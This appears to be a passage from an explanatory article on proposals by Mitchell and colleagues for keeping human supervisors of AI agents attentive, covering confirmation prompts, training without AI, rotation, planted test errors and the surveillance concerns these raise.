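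If a question took 30 seconds to answer, asking it for 50 actions a day would take 25 minutes, while asking it for only the five most serious would take two and a half. People are also less likely to answer by habit if the question is limited to serious actions. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. A vendor that adds this friction could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, unless employers ask for the friction.

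Their training proposals include regular work without AI, practice in spotting the errors an AI is likely to make, and learning to notice when one's own attention is fading. Working without AI maintains knowledge of the task, which stays valid when the AI is updated. Half a day of this every two weeks would take 5% of a full-time employee's working hours. Lessons about an agent's typical errors take less time but need to be revised more often.

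To limit fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long or risky tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. With rotation, someone who returns to a fast-changing agent after a month may have missed several updates, so a short handover on what has changed would help. Freelancers and very small firms may have nobody to rotate with.

Employers could check whether these measures work by planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether supervisors catch them. A missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. Planted errors might also keep supervisors alert by making errors less rare. Employers could also test for outdated knowledge by planting the same kinds of error before and after an update and comparing how many supervisors catch them.

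Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge performance. People may also learn to satisfy the measure. If an employer treats quick approvals as a sign of carelessness, a supervisor can wait 20 seconds and click "approve" without reading the request. The proposals draw on research into automation and human attention, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together on people supervising agents.
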